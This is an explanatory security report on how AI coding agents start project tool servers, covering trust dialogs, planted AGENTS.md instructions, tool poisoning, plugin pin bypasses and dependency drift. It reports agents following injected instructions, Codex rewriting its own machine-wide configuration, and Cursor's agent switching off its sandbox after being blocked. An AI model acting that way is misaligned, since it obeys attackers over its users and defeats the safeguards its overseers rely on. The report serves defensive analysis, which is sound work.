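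Adversa AI gives two accounts of how Anthropic fixed that flaw. According to one table, Anthropic blocked the setting in project files. According to a fuller account, the setting still works from a project file, but Claude Code first shows a red warning with "No, exit" preselected. The fuller account is probably right, because it includes a screenshot of the warning. Under either fix, the project can no longer suppress the question by itself.

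The VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, had a comparable flaw. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that the extension started servers from a project's `.amazonq/mcp.json` when a developer opened the folder. Those servers inherited the developer's environment variables, which can include credentials for Amazon's cloud. *The Workspace Trap* (Hayes, 2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12957, with a severity of 8.5 out of 10. Amazon fixed it in version 1.65.0 of the language server, a background program that the extension depends on. The language server updates itself unless the customer's network prevents it, so most users didn't have to do anything.

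The details about Amazon Q deserve some caution because Hayes gives version 2.0.65 as the fix for CVE-2025-59536, while the official record gives 1.0.111. VS Code's Restricted Mode turns off many extensions in an unfamiliar folder, but Hayes doesn't say whether it would have stopped this attack.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-59536 by 3 October 2025, according to MITRE. It had also recorded none of CVE-2026-33068 by 20 March 2026, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026). Both entries date from about the time of publication, so they don't cover attacks noticed later.

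Nobody disputed that these were vulnerabilities, and the makers issued fixes. If a product has a trust dialog, code that runs before the user answers it breaks the product's own rule.

### Projects that approve their own servers

Anthropic told Adversa AI that CVE-2025-59536 was a violation because servers started before the user accepted the dialog, and that starting them after the user accepts is intended behavior. Adversa's *TrustFall* report of May 2026 covers what happens just after the user accepts.

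A repository can contain both a launch entry for a server and a settings file that approves it. When the developer accepts the folder dialog, Claude Code reads both files and starts the server without a server approval prompt, so whoever wrote the repository has approved the server on the developer's behalf.

Adversa examined this in Claude Code 2.1.129 and then checked Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four started a project's servers once the user agreed to trust the folder, but their trust dialogs showed different information beforehand.

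| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP? | Does it list the project's servers? | Which answer is preselected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust the folder |
| Gemini CLI | Yes, with a warning | Yes, by name | Trust the folder |
| Cursor CLI | Yes, with a warning | No | Trust the folder |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust the folder |

Each dialog preselects trust, so a user can start the servers just by pressing Enter. Gemini CLI's dialog gives users the most information, but it lists servers by name, and an attacker can give a harmful server a harmless-looking name such as `orders-db` or `linter`. Users would learn more from seeing the launch command.

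Claude Code's dialog used to warn that `.mcp.json` could execute code, but Anthropic removed that warning in version 2.1. Users who saw it could trust everything, trust the folder with its tool servers turned off, or refuse. The current dialog asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and adds that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". "Here" understates what the user is allowing, because a local server isn't confined to the project's folder.

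The old dialog let users refuse a project's servers and still get their work done. Losing that middle answer probably matters more than losing the warning. Most people in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a better-worded warning would reach only some users. But a cautious developer who wants to work on an unfamiliar project must now either accept its servers or give up the agent. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, made this point about a different set of flaws in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). He said refusing trust makes an agent unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He is exaggerating, and he sells an alternative, but the incentive he describes is real.

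Adversa's other complaint is that Claude Code treats risky settings inconsistently. It ignores several of them if they come from a project file, including `autoMode`, which approves the agent's built-in tools automatically. It accepts `bypassPermissions` from a project only after the separate red warning. Yet it accepts `enableAllProjectMcpServers` and `enabledMcpjsonServers`, which approve a project's tool servers, with no warning beyond the folder dialog. It also accepts `permissions.allow`, which lets a project approve particular tool calls in advance.

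Adversa considers the server settings strictly more dangerous than `bypassPermissions`, because a server runs immediately, while `bypassPermissions` only removes prompts for actions that the model still has to choose. This slightly overstates the difference, since a repository can also contain instructions for the model, so a project that turns off the prompts may still get its commands run, though less reliably. But the server settings are at least as dangerous, so their weaker protection seems odd. Anthropic replied that the two kinds of setting operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning adds a layer of defence on one surface and doesn't reveal a missing boundary on the other. This explains how the difference arose better than it justifies it to a user, whose machine is equally exposed either way.

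Anthropic declined the report. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary at the folder dialog but objects that the dialog gives developers too little information about what they are agreeing to.

Adversa proposes three changes to Claude Code:

- It should accept approvals for project servers only from places outside the repository, such as the user's own settings or an administrator's.
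- A separate dialog about tool servers should follow the folder dialog, with refusal preselected.
- Each new server should need its own approval.

Ignoring approvals inside the repository would solve the problem most directly, and it would add little work for a team, since each member would opt in only once. But Adversa would tie each new server's approval to its name, which would bring back the stale approvals that Belt found in Claude Code.

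Adversa also warned in May that a repository could include `.claude/settings.local.json` and that nothing ensured the developer had written it. Anthropic's Git check on that file, in place by November 2026, addresses this. But approvals in the shared settings file still take effect once the user trusts the folder, so the main route in *TrustFall* appears to remain open.

### One yes for more than the dialog shows

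A project doesn't need to approve its own servers if the application never asks the user about them separately. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found in August that OpenAI's Codex has a careful approval process for one kind of startup command and none for another.

The careful approval covers a project's hooks. OpenAI built it up over several releases:

- Codex 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from projects that the user had not trusted.
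- Codex 0.129.0 began computing a content hash of each hook's definition and skipping the hook until the user had reviewed it. This applies to all hooks except those an administrator manages.
- Codex 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

A new or changed hook therefore can't run silently, even in a folder the user trusted long ago. Datadog's researchers found a way to get the same result without a hook, using the project's launch entries. Once the user trusted the folder, Codex started the project's local servers without further review, before the user typed a request. In the tests, a server could start while a hook was still waiting for approval.

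A hook and a launch entry do much the same thing, since each gives Codex a command to run on the user's machine. A developer who has just seen Codex ask about hooks might reasonably conclude that it asks about every command in the project, and so be less likely to notice when another command runs without a prompt.

The hook review also weakens OpenAI's argument to Mindgard about approval fatigue. Codex now requests approval again when someone changes a hook's definition, so OpenAI evidently considers repeated prompts acceptable for at least one kind of startup command. Hooks may change less often than launch entries, but neither Datadog nor Mindgard gives figures on this. Datadog doesn't say which version of Codex it used to test the servers, and it reports no response from OpenAI.

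Datadog got code to run in Claude Code without a hook or a tool server. A project's settings can define environment variables for a session, including the one that lists the folders where the system looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git at startup to learn about the repository. The researchers changed the list of folders so that Claude Code ran a program from the repository instead of the real Git. Nothing in the folder dialog would have led a user to expect this. As with the older Yarn flaw, the attack used an ordinary helper program, but here the user had already accepted the dialog.

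This result limits what a better dialog could achieve. A host application can list a project's servers and hooks because it starts them deliberately. Listing every variable that might alter some other program is much harder, and Datadog Security Labs argues that a blocklist of dangerous variable names will always be incomplete. The application could instead refuse to take such variables from a project, or find its own helper programs by a fixed path. Datadog also recommends that developers treat trusting a project like running its setup script. This is sound advice, but it puts the burden on the person who knows least about the project.

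An installation dialog can include a command without keeping it in view. Adversa AI describes a case it calls DeepJack, in which a link opened Cursor's installation dialog and the command scrolled out of view before the user approved it. The protocol's SEP-1024 rule against shortened commands addresses this danger, but a dialog may technically comply even if the user has to scroll to see the full command.

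Attackers already exploit developers' trust in project folders. Datadog cites a campaign that Microsoft described, in which fake recruiters asked developers to copy and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran tasks from those projects. It also cites three malicious packages that installed hooks in Claude Code. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. Security scanners failed to detect the file for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, a scanning service. Google's analysts linked it to a known attacker.

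These attacks show that people can be persuaded to trust a stranger's folder, which an attack through a launch entry would also require. A job applicant told to open a project has a strong reason to click yes. But the attacks used editor tasks and hooks, so they aren't direct evidence that criminals exploit launch entries.

### Agents that write the configuration themselves

A host application usually assumes that the user chose each entry in their configuration file. That assumption was safe when only people edited the file, but agents now edit files too, with the user's permissions. If text from an untrusted source can cause an agent to add a launch entry for a server, the application may later start that server as if the user had chosen it.

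CVE-2025-54135, a vulnerability in Cursor, was an early example. A message from outside could lead the agent to change a file in a way that added a new command. Cursor asked the user only about the file change, and it ran the command without waiting for the answer.

The code editor Windsurf had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-30615, which OX Security disclosed in April 2026. Text that the agent read could change the local configuration and register a harmful server, which then ran without further action by the user. A trust dialog at startup would not necessarily have prevented this attack, because by Hayes's description it worked by rewriting the configuration. Hayes nevertheless groups it with the Amazon Q flaw as a case of configuration that runs when a folder opens.

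Checking a project in advance may not help either. In an attack that Adversa AI calls SymJack, a disguised file copy adds the harmful settings only after the user has answered the trust dialog.

#### The planted file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security reported that its software had blocked a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a package that researchers already knew was malicious. The instruction to install it came from a file named `AGENTS.md` in the user's Downloads folder. Coding agents look for files with this name and follow them as a project's working instructions.

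The malicious instructions were 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), their length and dull tone helped, because agents refuse a short request to install the package. Codex follows an instruction file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and a website can save a file to Downloads without the user's approval.

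Forever reproduced the attack with the file from the customer's computer. When the researchers started Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) adds that Codex registered a new tool server in `~/.codex/config.toml`, the configuration file for the whole machine, so later sessions in other folders loaded the server too. A developer who deleted the planted file and went back to the web-shop project could still start the attacker's server there, even though nobody had tampered with that repository.

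Forever reports that Codex "ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts". In most of its tests, Forever replaced the malicious package with a harmless one that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine, so the percentage mainly measures how often Codex obeyed the file. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attempts, so more than 90% could mean eleven of twelve attempts or a far larger series. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that nobody has checked the figures independently and that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents.

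According to Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, it is also unknown how the real file got into the customer's folder. The paper's subtitle describes attackers dropping instructions into the folder from the web, and the paper shows that a website could do this. The evidence establishes that someone wrote a working attack file and that it reached a real machine, but not whether it came from a website.

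Forever adds that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. These customers are companies, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all developers do this.

#### Is there anything to repair?

Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch here, because an agent that follows the instructions in its folder is working as intended. It compares the agent to a browser that correctly displays a fraudulent page. The comparison fits reading the file but not changing the configuration, because a browser doesn't let a page rewrite its security settings. Codex could still follow project instructions but require a person's approval, outside the conversation with the model, before it adds a server to the machine-wide configuration.

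Forever's tests with Claude Code give some support for such a barrier. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change to its settings, and the researchers found it much harder to fool. They wrote a different file for it, which presented the change as a company's internal gateway and redirected requests to a server they controlled. Claude Code complied about half the time, which is hardly reassuring, and in about a fifth of the tests the researchers' code also ran within the same session. Because the attacks differed, the gap between 50% and 90% doesn't measure how much the approval step helps.

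The redirect has the same effect as CVE-2026-21852, which Anthropic had fixed at the start of the year. That fix addressed a setting that arrived with a project, but in Forever's test the agent saved the setting itself. A setting's safety can depend on who wrote it, which files don't normally record.

OpenAI had considered planted instructions before, when NVIDIA's security researchers built a malicious software library that wrote an `AGENTS.md` file for Codex to follow. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. The reply was fair in that case, because a malicious library can already run code on the machine. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Downloads folder, where an attacker may start with only a web page and need the agent's cooperation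 to run programs.

An agent may also weaken its own restrictions without being told to. In a test of Cursor's built-in browser, Forever hid a command behind a button on a web page. The agent asked to run the command and the user approved it with one keypress, but Cursor's sandbox blocked it. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to, according to Help Net Security. The attack didn't work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026, three weeks after Forever reported it. If an agent can turn off its own sandbox, the restriction depends on the model's judgement, which the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary.

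### Runs with nobody to ask

Suppose the web-shop team's build server runs Claude Code on every pull request to write a first review, and a stranger opens a pull request that adds a launch entry. Claude Code loads a project's servers without approval in a headless run, so the stranger's command can start on the build server before anyone on the team has looked at the change.

Teams often set up such reviews with Anthropic's official GitHub action, a ready-made step for automated builds. Adversa AI found that the action automatically enables a project's tool servers. The attack in *TrustFall* needs only a launch entry on the build server, while on a developer's laptop it also needs a setting that approves the entry and a press of Enter.

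In Adversa's demonstration on its own test repository, a server from the project sent the build machine's environment variables to an outside address within seconds, including a fake secret that the researchers had planted to make the leak visible. On a real build server, the same variables may hold the keys to publish the web shop or reach its cloud account. How much a stranger could gain this way depends on which secrets the team gives the job and on whether GitHub holds the run until a maintainer approves it.

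Anthropic's usual defence of folder trust is weak for a headless run, where no dialog appears and nobody accepts anything. Whoever set up the automated job did decide to run an agent on pull requests, and the best reply is that this decision gave consent in advance. But that person may not have known that the agent would also start any program named in a pull request, and they could not have seen launch entries that didn't exist yet.

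When a maintainer approves an outsider's run on GitHub, the approval is closer to informed consent, because the maintainer can read the pull request first. But it is informed only if the maintainer knows that `.mcp.json` can start a program. Adversa suggests a check that fails when a pull request adds or changes this file, so that a person reviews it before the agent runs. It also advises teams to run the agent only on branches that someone has already reviewed. To follow that advice, the web-shop team would have to give up the automatic first review, or at least run it without the project's servers.

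Running without a person present is a risk with other agents too. Waizman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* that Codex, in its non-interactive mode, followed malicious instructions in a project's `AGENTS.md` before starting on the user's request. The attack used the model's ability to run commands and needed no tool server. A developer might have noticed the unrelated activity in an interactive session, but in a headless run the first sign may be a log line that nobody reads.

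A safer default would be to leave a project's servers off in a headless run unless someone had already approved them in settings that the project can't change. Some automated jobs need those servers and would stop working when the default changed. Their owners could fix this by naming each server once in the job's own configuration, which is little work compared with replacing stolen keys. Anthropic has already moved in this direction by making the helper commands for remote servers' login headers require folder trust even in a headless run.

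### Five rules for asking

The startup order, the source of an approval and the content of the dialog each need a separate fix. A dialog that lists every command doesn't help if the commands have already run. Even when it appears in time, it doesn't help if a project file can answer it for the user. Each rule below would have prevented one group of failures and is already used in a product, though usually for only part of what that product runs.

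| Rule | What broke it | Where a product already follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before running anything from the project | Claude Code and Amazon Q started servers before the user had agreed | Claude Code has delayed project servers until after its dialog since version 1.0.111 |
| Never let the party that wants permission give the answer | Settings in a repository approved the repository's own servers | Claude Code ignores `autoMode` in a project's settings |
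| Show what will run | Codex started project servers on folder trust alone | Codex has users review the definition of each hook |
| Keep approval settings out of the agent's reach | Codex added a server to its configuration for the whole machine | Administrators can deploy Claude Code settings that the operating system protects from changes by the user |
| Treat no answer as no | Claude Code loads project servers in headless runs | Claude Code refuses calls to claude.ai tools marked "ask" in a mode that never prompts |

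## What can change behind an unchanged configuration?

Suppose the web-shop team goes back to the published order-database package, so that the launch command in `.mcp.json` is again `npx -y @example/orders-db-server`, and nobody edits the file for six months. A host application that compares the launch entry with the approved one, as Cursor did after its July 2025 fix, finds no difference and starts the server without a prompt. But the program it starts in June may differ greatly from the one it started in January, because the entry specifies only where `npx` gets the program.

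Changes can happen at five layers, and a check at one layer usually misses changes at the others.

| Layer | A change in the web-shop project | What would notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch entry | A colleague edits the command or its arguments | A comparison with the approved entry |
| Package version | `npx` fetches version 2.4.0 instead of 2.3.1 | A stored version number and content hash of the package |
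| Dependencies | The package loads a newer database library | A full list of installed packages, compared at each start |
| Tool definitions | The description of `find_orders` gains a sentence | A comparison with the definitions from the time of approval |
| Behaviour | `find_orders` starts returning customers' addresses | Someone who examines the results, logs or network traffic |

Most changes in the lower rows are benign, and many are improvements, such as a security fix in a library. If a host application asked users to approve every one, they would soon click yes out of habit.

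### Which version of the package runs

The entry for `orders-db` contains a package name but no version, so `npx` selects the release to run. Any entry that uses an npm or Python package runner can fetch new code from a public registry the next time the user opens a session, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. The developer would see the same server name and probably the same tools.

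Pinning the version in the configuration, as in `@example/orders-db-server@2.3.1`, prevents most changes to the code that runs. The npm registry and its Python counterpart, PyPI, don't let publishers replace the files of a published version. A Git tag gives less protection, because the repository's owner can move it to different code.

In September 2025 Koi Security reported that a published server had turned malicious in an update. The server, an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, let an agent send email through the mail service Postmark, though Postmark had not published it. Its first fifteen versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of the downloads led to active use, and so estimated that some 300 organisations were using it.

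A user whose launch entry named the package without a version could receive the malicious release without editing or approving anything. Pinning an earlier version would have kept it out, but a user who first installed and pinned version 1.0.16 would have kept the malicious code. Comparing tool descriptions wouldn't have revealed the change, because the new line was in the code that sent the mail. The intended recipients still got their messages, so neither the user nor the agent had a reason to suspect anything. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but that didn't remove the copies on users' machines.

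Some tools can detect a new version from outside the host application. mcpguards' *mcp-lock* finds the launch entries on a machine and records the exact version and content hash of each npm package they name. A later check fails if either has changed. If `npx` chooses the version at launch, this check has the same weakness as an approval prompt, because a package that passed on the build server in the morning may have a newer release by the afternoon. *mcp-lock* can prevent this by writing the version into the launch entry, but it skips servers from PyPI.

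A catalogue can also review updates for its users. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, pins the servers in its MCP catalogue to particular commits. When someone proposes moving a pin to a newer commit, Claude Code and Codex check the new code for malicious or risky behaviour, and a person makes the final decision. The human decision matters because, as Docker acknowledges, text hidden in the code could manipulate the AI reviewers. With such a review, the web-shop team could rely on someone having read the changes instead of guessing about a version number.

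### The packages underneath

A tool server usually depends on other packages. The order-database package might load one library to query the database, another to check login tokens and a third to handle MCP messages, and each of those loads others. A package usually accepts a range of versions for each dependency, and the installer picks one. Two developers who install the same version of the server on different days can therefore get different code.

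Programmers use a lock file to keep package versions from changing. It lists the exact version of every installed package, and it works only if the installer reads it. According to Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool*, a good lock file also covers the dependencies of dependencies, and some formats list the content hashes that the installer may accept.

James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found that specifying an exact version of a tool server doesn't always fix the versions of its dependencies. In his company's lab, an administrator's workstation ran several tool servers that the host application started with `uvx`, a launcher for Python packages similar to `npx`. Each launch entry named an exact release tag, package version or commit. Help Net Security reported that one of the servers still ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over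 five weeks, though nobody had changed the configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library for login tokens and the MCP development kit.

Lagermann traced the problem in one community server to the launcher, `uvx`. The project had a lock file with hashes, but `uvx` ignored it and installed from the package's looser list of declared dependencies. Whenever `uvx` rebuilt the server's environment, it chose about 60 packages afresh from PyPI.

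The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and most starts reused a cached environment instead of rebuilding it. The cache still held 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one for every two days.

A hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours before someone removes it, so whether a workstation installs it depends on when those rebuilds happen. As an illustration, suppose attackers take over one of the server's libraries, their version stays on PyPI for six hours, and the server accepts that version. A workstation that rebuilds every two days, at unpredictable times, has about a one in eight chance of installing it. Among ten such workstations, the chance that at least one installs it is about three in four. In June 2026, a worm spread through MCP-themed packages on PyPI and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

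The possible damage depends on what the server can reach. In one week, the servers on Corelight's workstation connected over 1,600 times to the firewall and ten other management systems. Someone who got code into any of the 69 packages would have had the administrator's access to whatever that server managed.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry. That count combines servers that may fetch new code at every launch with servers that do so only when someone installs them or builds a container image. The second group is much less exposed, because a person starts the process. Lagermann also said that every administrator he had talked to used at least one server with the problem. His evidence is anecdotal, and he was looking for the problem, but the pattern appears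 to be common given the 23 servers found in the review.

Dependencies can also be a problem without changing. In *The MCP package looked clean. The installed tree did not*, Bindfort examined 31 server packages from npm and PyPI. Checking the packages themselves produced one finding, while scanning everything they installed produced 69, of which 36 were critical or high in severity. Those findings came from 11 of the 31 servers. An attacker may not be able to reach a library's known vulnerability through the server, and Bindfort published the figures to promote its own scanning. Still, someone who checks only the top-level package before approving a server has missed most of the code that will run.

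### What freezing a server costs

Corelight tested a stricter setup on five servers. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks. Each time, the list of installed packages matched the list from the day of installation.

This is good evidence that freezing stops the drift, but the comparison covered only lists of packages, so it would not have revealed an attacker who edited an installed file without changing the version number. Because that attacker would already need access to the machine, this gap is smaller than the one Corelight closed.

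When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones `uvx` would have fetched that day, and some of them were important for security. Freezing the server lowered the risk of receiving a malicious update but raised the risk of missing a fix. Which risk is worse depends on how closely someone watches for vulnerabilities. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains every night and updates them the next morning if he finds a vulnerability. A web-shop team with four developers is unlikely to do that, so a weekly update that one person reviews may be safer for them than a frozen server that everybody forgets.

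This kind of update also gives the team a natural time for approval. One developer can examine the new lock file before the others receive the new version. With the original entry, each developer gets a slightly different server on a different day, and no two of them can be sure they approved the same server.

Lagermann notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that distribute them. One company that runs an exchange for AI agents added a check for the problem to its security review, and a vendor began repackaging its server.

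### Plugins with a pin that nobody checked

Plugins can contain tool servers, and a user who installs a plugin approves everything in it at once. Red Hat (2026), a software company, points out that a plugin's instructions may run a command that runs a script that contacts a tool server, though the user agreed only to the installation. In the setup Red Hat describes, reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on the default branch at the time.

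A marketplace (a catalogue of plugins) can prevent this by pinning a plugin to a commit. The pin is the commit's 40-character hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. Someone reviews that state, and every user should then receive it. GitHub recommends such pins in its Copilot CLI documentation and describes the resulting installations as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves".

On 17 September 2026 the security company Air Security disclosed that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. It called the flaw Plugin4Shell. All four agents requested the reviewed commit from Git, but none of them checked that they had received it. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git allows a branch to have a name that looks just like a commit's hash, and may use the branch when the two conflict. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could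 use this to deliver unreviewed code, and the agent would report a clean installation at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw with the same result.

Even an honest marketplace with careful reviewers could not fix the flaw by itself, because the reviewers had checked the right code and the ambiguity arose later, on the user's machine. The agent has to compare the commit it received with the pinned one and stop if they differ, which takes about one line of code.

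Air Security calls the flaw "zero-click" because of automatic updates. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. When the marketplace moves a plugin's pin to a newly reviewed commit, the agent downloads the plugin again and can receive the attacker's code instead. The label is fair only for people who have already installed the plugin, and the attacker must also control the plugin's repository.

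Air Security argues that gaining such control is realistic. In earlier research, it built a plugin that spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also found 925 skills (packaged instructions for agents) that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and reached 134,000 agents. These figures support the claim that ownership changes hands, but they are not evidence that anyone used Plugin4Shell. Air Security sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, so it has a commercial interest in the flaw looking serious.

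The companies responded quite differently after Air Security contacted them in June 2026.

| Agent | Repaired version | What is known about the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed it to Air Security; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The public list of changes includes a check of pinned plugins; Air Security verified it on 12 August |
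| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub points to a block on its own platform |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google has deprecated the program |

The details about release notes come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared Air Security's account with the companies' own pages in late September. Anyone who relies on Claude Code's release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to update quickly.

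GitHub and Air Security disagree about where Copilot's protection should be. GitHub replied that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes, as ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports. Air Security agrees but objects that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts. GitHub's documentation confirms this, listing any Git address as a valid source. Bitbucket, another hosting service, and servers that companies run themselves may allow the names. GitHub's block therefore protects Copilot users whose plugins all come from GitHub against this version of the attack, but not companies with plugins on their own Git servers. GitHub's statement that pins are immune to branch moves was still in its documentation on 23 October.

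Copilot is more cautious about automatic updates. At the start of a session in a trusted folder, it updates plugins from its built-in marketplace. It also updates plugins from marketplaces the user added, but only if the user or an administrator has turned on automatic updates for them. Copilot ignores this setting in a repository, so a project can't turn it on. As a result, fewer people could receive a swapped plugin without clicking anything.

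Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which has no plugin pins of this kind and so avoids this flaw. But the lack of pins does not in itself protect users, so whether they are better off depends on how Antigravity controls plugin updates.

### Instructions hidden in a tool definition

A server can send new tool definitions even if every file on the machine stays the same. The model reads these definitions as text, so whoever writes them can include hidden instructions for other actions. Researchers call this form of prompt injection tool poisoning.

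The security company Invariant Labs described the attack in *MCP Security Notification* in April 2025. Its demonstration server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and include their contents in the tool's input, and Cursor's agent followed them. The approval prompt didn't show the whole input, so the user would have seen what looked like a request to add numbers.

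A user who inspects every definition before the first call could catch this, but the server can also offer a harmless tool and replace its description after the user approves it. Invariant called this a "rug pull". That month the company demonstrated it with a server running alongside a genuine WhatsApp server. After the switch, the new description led the agent to send the user's message history to an outsider through the WhatsApp server. So one server's description can change how the agent uses another server's tools, and the attacker's own server may never receive a suspicious call.

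Remote servers make it easier to swap a tool's definition because the operator can change it without publishing an update. The operator could also send different definitions to different users, so a reviewer who receives a clean copy can't assume everyone else received the same one. A local server can do something similar if its code downloads the descriptions when it starts.

### What happens when the tool list changes

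The protocol lets a server announce that its tools have changed by sending `notifications/tools/list_changed`. The message doesn't include the changes, so to find them the host application has to send `tools/list` again and compare the new list with the old one.

This feature exists for convenience. For example, the order-database server might add a refund tool after a manager signs in, and the agent can then use it without restarting. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code refreshes the list automatically when it receives the notification. The protocol doesn't require a host application to show the user what changed or to ask for a new approval. A malicious server can also change its definitions without sending the notification, since the application will read the new ones the next time it requests the list.

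Claude Code's permission rules refer to tools by name, so an existing rule that allows `find_orders` still matches after the server rewrites the tool's description. The server can also change a tool's annotations, so it could later mark a tool that deletes orders as read-only.

An add-on called *mcpseal* computes a hash of every tool on the user's servers, then routes the host application's messages through its own program. If a tool's definition no longer matches its hash, the user can compare the old and new descriptions and approve or block the tool. For `find_orders`, a developer would be able to read the otherwise invisible change in a few seconds.

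The comparison would also flag a corrected spelling mistake. The case for asking again depends on the prompts being rare, but how often they would appear is unknown. A team that uses three stable servers might see almost none, while someone connected to a dozen remote services under active development could see several a week and would probably start approving them unread. A tool definition has no version number to distinguish a minor edit from a new function, so the host application or the user has to judge each difference.

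### How often models follow poisoned definitions

Zhiqiang Wang and colleagues tested this systematically in *MCPTox*, a benchmark from August 2025. They took 353 real tools from 45 working servers and used a language model to write more than 1,300 poisoned tool definitions. In each test, the agent received an ordinary user request, with a poisoned definition among the genuine ones. Some poisoned definitions contained instructions to take an extra action, such as reading a private file, and others contained instructions to change the input to a legitimate tool. An attack counted as successful if the agent used a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action, so the poisoned tool never had to run.

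Wang and colleagues tested 20 models. The attacks worked best on OpenAI's o1-mini, with a success rate of 72.8%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases, so the models hardly ever recognised the attack and objected. An attack can also fail without a refusal, if the model ignores the planted text or tries to follow it and fails. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which the researchers attributed to the models' greater skill at following instructions.

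*MCP-ITP* (2026) used the same set of tools to test how much automatic rewriting could improve an attack. Its program repeatedly rewrote poisoned definitions, using feedback from one model on whether the attack worked and from another on whether it looked suspicious. Across 12 models, the highest success rate was 84.2% and the lowest detection rate was 0.3%. These results are more worrying for defenders who rely on a scanner than for those who compare definitions, because a comparison detects a change however innocent the new words look.

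In both benchmarks, the poisoned text was present from the start, so neither tested a swap after approval. A swap makes little difference to the model, which reads the current definition either way. It matters because the person may have examined the first version and has no reason to examine the definition again.

The age of the models matters more. The o1-mini model dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the *MCPTox* percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would obey a poisoned description today. The closest recent evidence is Forever Security's October 2026 test, in which Codex followed a planted instruction file in more than 90% of attempts. But Codex treats such a file as a legitimate source of instructions, and it may be less likely to obey a tool description. The evidence doesn't justify assuming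 that newer models have solved the problem or quoting 72.8% as the current risk.

It is also unclear how many published servers are poisoned. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) reported signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of the servers scanned for it. But scanners flag suspicious wording, and an honest developer can also write "always call this tool first" to make a product work better. A single scan also can't detect that a server's operator plans to change its description later.

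### When only the behaviour changes

The last layer is the hardest to check. Suppose `orders-db` is now a remote server that a supplier operates. The web address, the tool's name and its description are the same as in January, but in June the supplier starts keeping a copy of every query. The data stored by the host application would not change, and the user could not have pinned the server's code because they never had it.

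A local server can change in this way too, even if Corelight's method has frozen every package. It may fetch settings from the internet while it runs, or pass each request to a service that has changed. A colleague can also make `find_orders` return addresses by altering the order database, without changing the server.

A tool can stop working correctly because its description stays the same while the service behind it changes. *The MCP Server Graveyard* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes this happening gradually in servers that nobody maintains. The service may rename an input or start requiring one that used to be optional. The model still follows the old description, so the call fails, or the model fills the gap with a plausible guess. A check for changes in the tool definitions would correctly report none, so it would not alert the developer to the problem.

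Regular test calls can catch some of these failures. The web-shop team could call `find_orders` every morning with an invented customer and compare the response with a stored one. This would detect a renamed field or an unexpected address, but not a supplier that copies queries. A malicious server could also be programmed to recognise the test and return the correct result.

Network monitoring helps only if the data goes to an unusual destination. In the `postmark-mcp` case, the hidden copies of emails went out through Postmark's service, which the server had to contact to do its job, so a rule that allowed connections only to Postmark would have let them through. The extra recipient would have been easier to find in the mail account's record of sent messages, which was kept outside both the agent and the server.

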